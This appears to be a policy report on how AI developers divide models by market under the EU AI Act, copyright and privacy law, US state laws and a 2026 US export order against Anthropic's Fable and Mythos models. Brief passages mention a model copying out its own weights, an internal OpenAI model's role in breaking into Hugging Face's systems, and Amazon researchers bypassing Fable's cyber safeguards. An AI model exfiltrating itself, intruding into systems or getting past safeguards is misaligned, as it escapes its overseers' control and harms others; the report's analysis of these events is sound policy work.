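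Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that providers should do the necessary evaluations, including tests in which people try to make the model misbehave, before first placing it on the market.

Security is hard to limit to Europe. Someone who steals the weights from a data centre in Virginia gets the same model as someone who steals them in Frankfurt, so protecting only the Frankfurt copy would achieve little. The Commission's AI Office also treats theft of the weights as a serious incident that the provider must report, including when the model itself copies them out.

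Reducing risk is easier to split by market. The Act addresses effects in the EU, so a developer could argue that filtering requests from European users is enough. This argument is weak for cyberattacks, since an attacker outside the EU could use the unfiltered version against a hospital in Lyon. It is stronger when the harm falls on the user, as when a chatbot manipulates the person it is talking to.

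### From a sale in Ireland to a run in Texas

Most of these duties begin when a provider places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, even free of charge. The provider might offer it through a programming interface, a website or a phone app, publish the weights for download, or copy them onto a customer's servers.

Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas from January to April, then launches it in the United States in May and in Ireland in July. The Irish launch triggers the duties in Article 53, which concern work the developer finished months earlier. The developer can still write the documentation and the public summary in July. But if its crawler ignored European opt-outs in January, it cannot go back and respect them. It has to retrain the model, keep it out of the EU, or sell it there and risk a fine.

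If the developer retrains the model without the disputed works, it will probably sell the new weights everywhere, unless American customers would notice a difference.

Much of the developer's compliance work has no effect on the model. An American user gets the same answers whether or not a file about the training run exists in Brussels. But the public summary can matter abroad, because an author in New York could read it and find grounds to sue under American law.

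Splitting a model after pretraining may not take the American version outside the AI Act. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pretraining run and to include anything the provider later does to the model. Read literally, this means that European and American versions fine-tuned from the same pretrained model are legally one model. The provider must assess systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, so the assessment could extend to a version that no European can use. However, the Commission's guidelines do not discuss regional versions, and in practice it might be satisfied with an assessment of the version on sale in Europe. The provider would probably need two pretraining runs to have two legally separate models.

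Different rules apply when another company makes the regional version. That company normally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Perplexity's retraining of R1 took an estimated 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is far below a third of even 10²³ operations, the level at which a model normally counts as general-purpose. A company that exceeds the one-third threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them.

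The Commission has also made a concession for older models. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance. They do not have to retrain those models or make them unlearn anything if this is impossible for past actions, if information about the training data is missing, or if retrieving it would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gap. A provider may therefore be able to meet a European duty about a finished training run with an explanation and leave the model's weights unchanged in every market.

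### Copyright in training that took place abroad

According to Recital 106, the copyright duty applies to every provider that places a model on the EU market, "regardless of the jurisdiction" where it did the copying. The stated aim is to stop providers from gaining an advantage in Europe by following lower copyright standards elsewhere. The law firm Freshfields sees this as an attempt to prevent a "race to the bottom" in AI training.

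Copyright law, however, is territorial. American law governs copying in Texas, and an author who relies on French copyright normally has to point to something that happened in France. *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) argues that recital 106 goes further than Article 53 because it extends European opt-out rules to training in other countries. The post adds that the EU's Court of Justice has consistently held that recitals cannot create duties by themselves.

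Article 53 requires "a policy to comply with Union law on copyright", but it is disputed whether that policy must cover copying done outside the EU. On a narrow reading, it need not, because EU copyright law does not govern copying in Texas, for example. On a broad reading, the policy is a condition of selling in Europe and can cover conduct anywhere. California used the same technique when it required pork sold in the state to come from pigs housed to its standards, including pigs raised in other states.

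The broad reading fits the rule's purpose better, since the narrow one would leave the rule with little effect on American developers. But the broad reading does not make copying in Texas an infringement of European copyright law. The Commission could fine a provider for an inadequate policy, but a French author would still need some other basis for a lawsuit.

Lawmakers could settle the question. In June 2025, MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* reported that the Commission was preparing to review the EU's Copyright Directive in 2026. Meanwhile, providers can show that they comply by signing the copyright chapter of a voluntary code of practice, which commits them to using crawlers that follow websites' instructions. A company that applies this commitment to all its crawlers does not need to know which reading is right.

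Rightsholders have also sued, and the place of training can matter less in court if the model itself contains a copy of their work. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court found that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, that this was a form of copying, and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover it. OpenAI could still appeal.

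A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about weights. The photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy by making the model available there. The judge rejected this argument because the weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on that point.

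The two cases involved different laws and different kinds of model, so they do not directly contradict each other. Still, the difference affects whether a developer can split a model by market. If weights can contain an illegal copy, a developer may infringe German copyright by putting them on a server in Germany, even if it trained the model in Texas. A filter that blocks song lyrics would not remove the copy. If the developer served German users from abroad instead, a court would probably look mainly at the model's answers, which the developer can filter for one country. If weights do not contain copies, a rightsholder who objects to training has to sue where the training took place.

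*Like Company v Google* could matter more than either ruling because the EU Court of Justice's interpretation binds national courts throughout the EU. The case began with a Hungarian press publisher's complaint about Google's chatbot. In 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training such a chatbot involves copying, whether the exception for text and data mining applies, and who is responsible when an answer contains part of a publisher's article. However, the questions do not directly concern training abroad, so the answers may not settle the dispute over recital 106.

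### Personal data in the training text

Web text contains a lot of information about identifiable people. Article 2 of the AI Act leaves EU data protection law in force, so a developer must also comply with the GDPR. The GDPR can apply to a company outside Europe if it offers services to people in the EU and uses their data in connection with those services.

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, issued an opinion on how the law applies to AI models. In its view, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since people may be able to extract some of the data. Unlawful training can make later use of the model unlawful too. In a serious case, a regulator could order the company to delete the training data or even the model.

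A company would struggle to satisfy an order to delete a model by offering a regional version, because every copy would come from the same unlawful training. But a regulator might accept a lesser remedy. If someone objects to what a chatbot says about them, the company can filter answers that mention them, and can do so only in Europe.

Regulators acted earlier in a 2024 dispute, when Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over X's use of European users' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using the posts it had processed for training between May and August of that year. The commitment covered only European data, but Grok users in every country would get a model trained without those posts. The reach of such a rule depends on which model the company trains with the remaining data, so it can affect Americans without giving them any privacy rights.

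### Models kept out of the EU

A developer can avoid the duties on model providers by keeping its model out of the EU, but another company may bring the model in. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into software and sells the software in Spain. The Commission then considers the model to be on the EU market and the American developer to be its provider, unless the developer has excluded use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". If it has, the Canadian company becomes the provider.

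The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations* that the guidelines do not explain how a developer should exclude the EU. The firm sees a possible opening for companies that want to release particular models only in some regions, whether because of customer demand or to avoid the duties. Meta, for example, has used licence terms to withhold some models from European companies. A developer that serves a model from its own machines has more control because it can also refuse European accounts.

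The Commission's broad view of what counts as one model limits developers' ability to exclude the EU. A developer that keeps one fine-tuned version out of the EU but sells another version from the same pretraining run there may not have excluded the model. Exclusion works best for an entire model, but then Europeans lose the product and everyone else gets weights unaffected by European rules.

#### Models used only inside the company

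Developers often use a model themselves before they sell it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it publicly (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). Some models are never sold. Internal use became a more urgent issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), OpenAI's own report found that a research model available only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

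Andrš argues that companies cannot assume the AI Act exempts such models. Recital 97 does exempt a provider that uses its own model for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that this exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Most frontier models therefore do not qualify, since they are well over the threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

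But losing an exception does not necessarily mean that the duties apply. A model that stays on servers in California, where only American staff use it, has not obviously reached the EU market. The Commission's guidelines might still cover it, since they treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product. For example, a developer might use an internal model to write most of the training data for a chatbot it sells in Europe. That use is arguably essential, although the guidelines do not discuss such a case.

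Pistillo suggests that the Act's rules on AI systems (finished products built around a model) may also cover internal use. These rules cover a system that a company supplies "for own use in the Union", which could include an internal assistant for engineers in a Dublin office. They also apply when people in the EU use a system's output, even if the system is elsewhere. Pistillo concludes that the Act can cover internal use, but treats the question as open.

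Incident reporting raises a similar problem. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but that companies may not have to report future ones. If an internal model falls outside the Act, the Commission is less likely to learn about a problem before the developer uses that model to build a commercial product.

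#### The research exemption

The AI Act also exempts models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to Recital 25, both exemptions are meant to protect innovation and scientific freedom.

The Act exempts development before a sale, yet it calls for notice of a pretraining run before the run begins. Pistillo distinguishes two situations. If a developer plans to sell a model with systemic risk in the EU, some duties start early because they are part of preparing the model for sale. If a model remains a research project, those duties may never apply.

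The research exemption probably does little for a frontier developer. A university could train a model only to study how learning works and then delete it, but a company usually wants its research to improve a product. If the company also uses the model to write code for that product, science is not the only purpose. Pistillo regards AI used to develop other AI as the hardest case, because companies can describe the same work as science or product development.

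### What the Commission can do

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. It can now request information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

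These powers cover providers based anywhere, and a provider outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative there. A lawyer quoted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* says a provider can be fined for refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation, even if its model is otherwise lawful. The article reports that the EU spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model before the company agreed in June 2026, when the Commission could not yet impose such a fine.

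The maximum fine also grows with sales outside Europe. At 3% of turnover, it would be $135 million based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of about $4.5 billion. The Act uses turnover from the previous financial year, so a fine in 2027 would depend on revenue in 2026. If Anthropic earned as much in the second half of that year as the $16.3 billion it earned in the first, the maximum would be almost $1 billion, about four times the estimated $250 million cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Retraining a model to avoid a large fine could therefore be worthwhile, although regulators do not usually impose the maximum.

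The power to withdraw a model has a clearer geographical limit, since the Commission can take a model off the European market but cannot stop its developer from selling the same weights in America. A developer that expects a long dispute may prefer to accept withdrawal from Europe and keep its model unchanged elsewhere.

It is still uncertain how strictly the Commission will use its powers. *EU AI Act provider briefing*, published by the law firm Slaughter and May in September 2026, warns that many of the issues most important to providers remain unclear. A cautious provider might apply a broad reading of the Act to all its models, while another might wait for the Commission to challenge it.

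### California, New York and Washington

American state laws mostly apply to the company. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million per violation.

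New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the state is creating an office to oversee the developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
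|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement or effective date | Enforcement since August 2, 2026 | In effect since January 1, 2026 | In effect from January 1, 2027 |
| Copyright policy for training | Yes | No | No |
| Public safety framework | Not required by the Act itself | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

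A company can satisfy both state laws with much the same framework if it follows the shorter reporting deadline. Splitting the model by market would gain it little, because the framework covers how the company manages the model rather than how it treats Californian users. People anywhere can read the framework once it is published. However, the states give developers a good deal of freedom over what the framework contains, so a duty to publish and follow one can have global reach without making any model much safer.

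Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which suggests they are below California's compute threshold. Any that used more than 10²⁵ would still fall under the EU's stricter tier. California is clearer than the EU about internal use, because SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally. This supports Almada's doubt that the EU has the strictest rule on every point.

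The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a national framework to replace conflicting state laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Since the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork law, arguing that a state law affects business elsewhere is probably not enough to persuade a court to strike it down.

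If Congress pre-empted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, American developers that sell in Europe would still have to comply with the AI Act. Pre-emption would remove duties that exist only in state law, such as California's explicit duty on internal use, but it would not undo a change to training that a developer had made for the EU.

Washington may also impose duties that conflict with Europe's. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes an unpublished federal framework that acts as a de facto licensing system for AI models. It is unclear which models the framework covers, or whether it bars developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, Europe could ask to evaluate a model that American officials forbid the developer to share. Changing the weights would not resolve that conflict, and the developer might have to keep the model out of Europe even if it met every European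 safety requirement.

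## Regional switches and the problem of telling users apart

A developer that keeps a model out of Europe, or gives Europeans a different version, has to decide for each request whether the user counts as European. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, changing what the user gets is easy, but telling whether the user is European is often harder. In June 2026 the American government told Anthropic to exclude foreigners from its two newest models, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not tell who was foreign.

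### How developers restrict a model by place

Developers usually start with a list of supported countries. OpenAI publishes one and makes free access depend on it, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while people are using them. Developers then need evidence of where each user is.

The quickest evidence of a user's location is the network address. Every connection to a website comes from a numbered internet address, and commercial databases match blocks of addresses to countries. The check takes a fraction of a second and the user does not notice it. However, a virtual private network (VPN) sends a user's traffic through a server somewhere else, so a person in Milan can appear to be in Montreal. The check also mistakes visitors for local users, such as a Canadian on holiday in Milan.

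Other checks connect the account to a country. A developer can text a verification code to the user's phone, whose number begins with a country code. It can look at the first digits of a payment card, which identify the issuing bank. It can also offer its app only in certain countries' app stores. These checks are harder to fool than a check of the network address, but people can rent foreign phone numbers, and users of a free service may never enter a card.

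Business customers are harder to check because the developer often sees only the customer's server. A software company in Toronto might send questions from thousands of its own users, in 20 countries, through a single account. The developer then has to rely on a contract in which the company promises not to serve users in certain places.

| Check | What it shows | Who it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
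| Network address | Where the connection seems to come from | VPN users and travellers |
| Phone number | Which country the number belongs to | People who rent a number or have moved |
| Payment card | Where the issuing bank is | People who kept a card from another country |
| App store | Which country the store account is registered in | People who use the website instead |
| Business contract | What the customer has promised | The customer's own users |

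These methods may be good enough for a rule about location, especially if the regulator accepts an honest effort, but none of them shows a user's nationality.

### Where the computation happens

Developers also let business customers choose where a model processes their data, but this choice doesn't determine who may use the model. Ansari describes an Anthropic setting that either keeps processing in the United States or allows it anywhere. Google and Amazon offer a choice of regions. OpenAI lets eligible customers pick a region for a project, at extra cost for its newer models. A bank in Lagos could choose American processing and still have all its users in Nigeria.

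A law that requires local processing is therefore fairly easy to confine to one country, because a developer knows where its machines are. Compliance is harder for a regulator to check, because the providers' records show which region accepted a request and where the software sent it, but do not prove which physical chip processed it.

A single question can also involve several countries. A user in one country may get an answer from a company based in a second, which runs the model in a data centre in a third. Each country may have some claim to regulate the exchange.

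Ansari rates 20 methods of governing deployed models and finds that major providers already sell the technology behind 15 of them, including restricting use by location and identifying account holders. The ratings are much lower when someone is trying to get around the controls. Ansari rates location restrictions as adequate against a company with few resources that deploys a model, but inadequate against a state, which can run a model on its own machines. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, although a second rater checked a sample of the readiness ratings and mostly agreed.

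Regional restrictions also need a provider to enforce them. If someone downloads a model's weights and runs them at home, no server checks where the request came from. Some networks split the work on a single request among machines in different countries, so no single operator controls the whole process.

### What X blocked everywhere and what it blocked locally

The social network X used both a worldwide block and a local one in January 2026, after users had been asking its chatbot, Grok, to make real people, including children, look undressed or sexualised in photographs. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, and California opened an investigation, according to PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*.

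On January 14, X announced that the Grok account on its network would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to all users everywhere, including paying subscribers. But X said it would block the creation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", the German broadcaster DW reported. X also limited image creation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers, to make it easier to hold people accountable for misuse.

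X had stopped users everywhere from editing a stranger's photograph but restricted the closely related feature for invented images by country, and its statement did not explain why. Photo editing had caused most of the outrage, so keeping it anywhere would probably have damaged X's reputation in every market. The law on invented images varies more between countries, and X would have lost users in places where such images were lawful if it had blocked them worldwide.

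The restrictions did not work well at first. On the evening of the announcement, reporters using a free account in the Grok app could still make revealing images of a person, according to TechYes' *X grok ai policy update deepfake bikini poses*. The Washington Times (2026) mentioned multiple reports that the editing block was not yet working, and TechSpot's *X has blocked Grok editing images real people* cited reports that it was easy to bypass. These reports date from the first days, so they do not show how well the restrictions worked later.

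The editing block was supposed to apply everywhere, so poor geofencing cannot explain its failures. X's announcement covered the Grok account and Grok inside X, but the reporters had used the separate Grok app. A company that serves one model through several products has to restrict each of them, or users can switch to an unrestricted one.

The EU has since made part of this decision for companies that operate there. Its ban on AI "nudification" systems, which lawmakers added to the AI Act in summer 2026, began to apply on December 2. As of December 5, it was too early to judge how providers had complied. The provider of a general image generator can comply by adding a filter, either in the EU alone or everywhere. X's editing block already nominally covered Europe, and X could extend its local block on new images to EU countries without changing the model. An app whose only purpose is to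 undress people cannot be made lawful, so its provider has to leave the EU.

### The order of June 12

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Anthropic had therefore already split one model by customer, with a late fork.

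Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. People disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested several of its older models and some from other companies, and reported that they could find the same vulnerabilities.

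Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, June 12. It barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

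The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) gives the compliance deadline as 90 minutes, while Anthropic has said the order took effect immediately. That evening Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

#### Was access to the model an export?

The Commerce Department used its power over exports to send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had fairly regularly sent chip companies such letters about specific buyers in China, but never one this broad.

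The letter cited Section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when an export might serve foreign military intelligence. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The first of these fits the order poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that it concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, such as China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the order covered citizens of every foreign country. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, complained that the order would keep even the British from using the best American models.

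It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet involves an export. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology is released to the person. A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the weights, which stay on the company's servers.

Rozenshtein separates three things the government might control. The weights are the clearest case, but a control on them would reach only foreign employees who handle them. The government might also control particular answers that contain information needed to build or use a restricted item. Controlling all access to the running model is the hardest to justify. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing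 law did not cover it.

The department could reply that access lets foreign rivals copy the model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice Anthropic has often complained about. The Harvard Law Review doubts this argument would succeed. People can also, with difficulty, work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version.

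On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the order's legal and factual basis (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on June 23. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He added that companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026).

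#### Why Anthropic could not sort its users

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the shutdown happened because the order took effect at once and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered it technically infeasible to block only foreigners at short notice.

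Geofencing would have let in some people the order barred and blocked others it did not bar. A French engineer working in Ohio has an American network address and probably an American phone and bank card, but the order barred that engineer from using the models. An American student in Paris looks foreign by some of these measures, but the order did not bar that student.

Even a passport would not always have shown whether a user counted as foreign, because the export rules do not treat foreign citizens with lawful permanent residence in the United States as foreign. Two French citizens in the same Ohio office could therefore have had different rights to use Fable, depending on their immigration status, which a developer does not normally know.

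Many users also reach a model indirectly. A company may build Claude into its sales software or into an agent that carries out tasks unsupervised. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that a foreign employee could trigger a request to a restricted model through such a tool without logging in to Claude. Anthropic would have seen only a request from an American company.

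Guessing users' nationality would have been risky at this scale. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has 100 million users, 70 million of them foreign, and infers nationality correctly 99% of the time. If it blocked everyone who seemed foreign, 700,000 foreigners would keep access and 300,000 Americans would lose it. A privacy regulator might accept that as a reasonable effort, but an order that requires a licence for any foreign user, with criminal penalties, leaves much less room for mistakes.

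#### How access returned

Access returned in two steps, the first of which covered Mythos 5 but not Fable. In a second letter on June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

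On June 30 the government lifted the controls on both models. Fable was available again worldwide on July 1. Mythos was available again to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to more partners in the US and abroad.

Fable came back with a stricter filter, a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. Anthropic says this one blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. These changes applied to every Fable user, American or foreign.

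### What made the order global

The order did not require Anthropic to change how it had trained the models. Refusing a request costs a developer almost nothing, and Anthropic already ran two versions of the same model for different customers, so the cost of duplication was close to zero. The order became global because identifying users cost too much, at least in the time available.

The second letter supports this explanation. The models were the same as two weeks earlier, but the government now sorted users by organisation instead of nationality. Anthropic knew which organisation held each account, and because the exemption included foreign employees, nobody had to check passports. Anthropic could therefore serve some customers and exclude the rest.

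| Whom a government tells the developer to exclude | What the developer has to know | Could Anthropic have split access in June 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone outside the United States | Where the user is | Probably, with some mistakes |
| Everyone except listed organisations | Which organisation holds the account | Yes, and it did so for Mythos after June 26 |
| Every foreign national, wherever they are | Each user's citizenship or immigration status | Not at short notice |

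Bradford's theory explains why a company might apply one country's strict rule to customers in countries with laxer ones. In June, the people affected beyond those the rule covered were mostly Americans, who lost access to models their own government had not forbidden them to use. The US government does not seem to have wanted this. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the rule probably focused on foreigners because export control was the only legal tool immediately available for what was really a dispute about safety.

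The new classifier is closer to an ordinary de facto effect. A programmer in Brazil now gets a stricter filter that Anthropic developed while negotiating with the American government, although no Brazilian law requires it. Anthropic could have kept the old filter for Americans, since the classifier is separate from the weights. But it would again have had to identify which users were American, and the bypass worked for users of any nationality. Anthropic also had its own reasons to fix a known weakness, so the order probably does not explain the whole change.

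### Whether identity checks have solved the problem

Before the order, Anthropic had begun asking some users for identification. The checks started in April 2026, and a new privacy policy set out the rules from July 8, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. The user photographs a government document and takes a selfie, and an outside company, Persona, compares the two. The process takes about five minutes.

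These checks could make a future order easier to apply to only some users. Anthropic could switch a model off for everyone and then readmit each person who proved they were American. Some customers might regain access within a day instead of waiting more than two weeks.

However, Anthropic did not design the checks for this purpose. One of its engineers said the policy applied "only to a small subset of users" and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic's new ID checks for Claude won't save Fable 5*. The policy covers individual accounts, but not business plans or companies that build Claude into their own software. Users can pass with a driving licence, which foreigners in the United States can also hold. To apply the June order, Anthropic would have needed proof of citizenship or permanent residence from every user, including people it deals with only through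 another company.

Businesses could do some of this work themselves. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their employees and offices could reach the restricted models, and whether any of those employees were foreigners. A developer could then restore access for companies that promised in a contract to keep foreigners out. Employers generally know more about their staff's immigration status than an AI company does, but a bank that uses Claude in customer service does not know the nationality of everyone who types a question.

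Checks also drive some customers away. Gizmodo describes a user who planned to stop using Claude because of its connection with Persona. The benefit of checks depends on how many customers a developer could keep. If most of its revenue came from abroad, readmitting Americans would recover less than half of the revenue it lost to an order like June's.

A repeat of the June order would probably still shut down a consumer model everywhere at first, though perhaps for less time. The government could avoid this by naming organisations or places instead of nationalities, or by giving the developer a few weeks to prepare.

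### China's draft controls on deploying models abroad

China has proposed a rule that developers could apply without knowing anything about their users. On October 16, 2026, it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' use of it through a website, an app or a programming interface, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*.

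Under the draft, a Chinese developer would have to go through export control before installing a restricted model on servers in Singapore, but it could use servers in China to answer questions from Singapore. It would only have to know where it put each copy of the weights. Under the June order, Anthropic needed a licence if the person asking the question was foreign, even if the weights stayed in an American data centre.

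This makes the Chinese rule much easier to confine, but the rule also restricts less. Foreigners could keep using the model and could try to copy its abilities by collecting its answers. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it would not cover the Chinese models that people abroad have already downloaded.

A rule about where copies of a model may run can affect who can use it. A German hospital that has to keep patient records in Europe could not send them to a server in China. If a Chinese developer could not get permission to run its model in Europe, the hospital would have to choose another one, even though neither government had barred it from using the Chinese model online.

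## Delayed, withheld and staged releases

A developer can also divide markets without changing the model. It can delay the launch in some regions, withhold the model from them entirely, or release it first to a small group of vetted customers. The developer avoids the cost of building a second version but gives up some revenue.

### What a late launch costs

Delaying a release in one market gives the developer time to finish its documents, ask regulators how they interpret a law, or see how they treat a competitor that launched first. It does not fix a fault in training, such as a crawler's failure to respect European opt-outs. Delay is therefore most useful when the law is unclear or the problem is in the service around the model.

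The developer in the earlier example keeps $1.25 billion of its EU revenue after running costs over the life of a model. If the model is on sale for a year and earns evenly, launching it in the EU 71 days late, as Anthropic once did, costs about $240 million. If the developer replaces the model after six months and would have earned the same total in that time, the delay costs about $490 million. The real loss would be smaller, because some Europeans would pay for an older model while they waited.

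CER points out that a manufacturer can send its goods elsewhere when one market becomes unattractive. An online service can usually reach customers in other markets already, so it cannot make up for missed European sales by selling more elsewhere. Delaying a European release therefore becomes less attractive as a company earns more in Europe and replaces its models faster.

A developer can also withdraw a service after launch. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy while keeping it available elsewhere. It restored the service about four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and adding an age check. Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable and Mythos in June 2026 was worldwide only because the company could not tell which users were foreign.

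### GovAI's study of 375 releases

The GovAI study covers 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the US. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Delays and non-releases generally became rarer over time. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. GovAI suggests that the companies had turned from research organisations into businesses with compliance staff and more reason to sell everywhere. Regulators had also clarified how data protection law applies to language models.

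The percentages count a small experimental model the same as a flagship, so GovAI also checked how long Europeans had waited for the best model available. It identified the best model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which ranks models by overall ability. Users in the UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model, and those in the EU waited once, for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024 and brought to its European web app 71 days later.

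Anthropic opened its API for Claude 3 Opus to European and American developers on the same day. A software company in Paris could build the model into its product in March, but a Parisian could not use it on Anthropic's website until May. The weights were the same, so a rule about how Anthropic trained them cannot easily explain the delay. The obstacle was more likely in the consumer service, where Anthropic deals directly with people and their data.

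#### How GovAI assigned causes

GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each of 68 delays and non-releases. It tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as too little computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product. The total of 68 is close to the sum of 11% and 7% of 375 (about 41 and 26), so GovAI seems to have counted a model twice if it was late in both the EU and the UK. The 68 cases may reflect considerably fewer separate decisions.

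Public sources often include the company's own explanation, and companies have a reason to blame regulators. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reports that many European policymakers believe companies delay products to make a political point. If they are right, GovAI's figure for regulation is too high. But a company worried about a regulator may prefer not to mention it, which would make the figure too low.

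The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, yet the companies held back more models from the EU. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Language support could also explain some of the gap, since a model that works only in English is more useful in the UK than in most of the EU.

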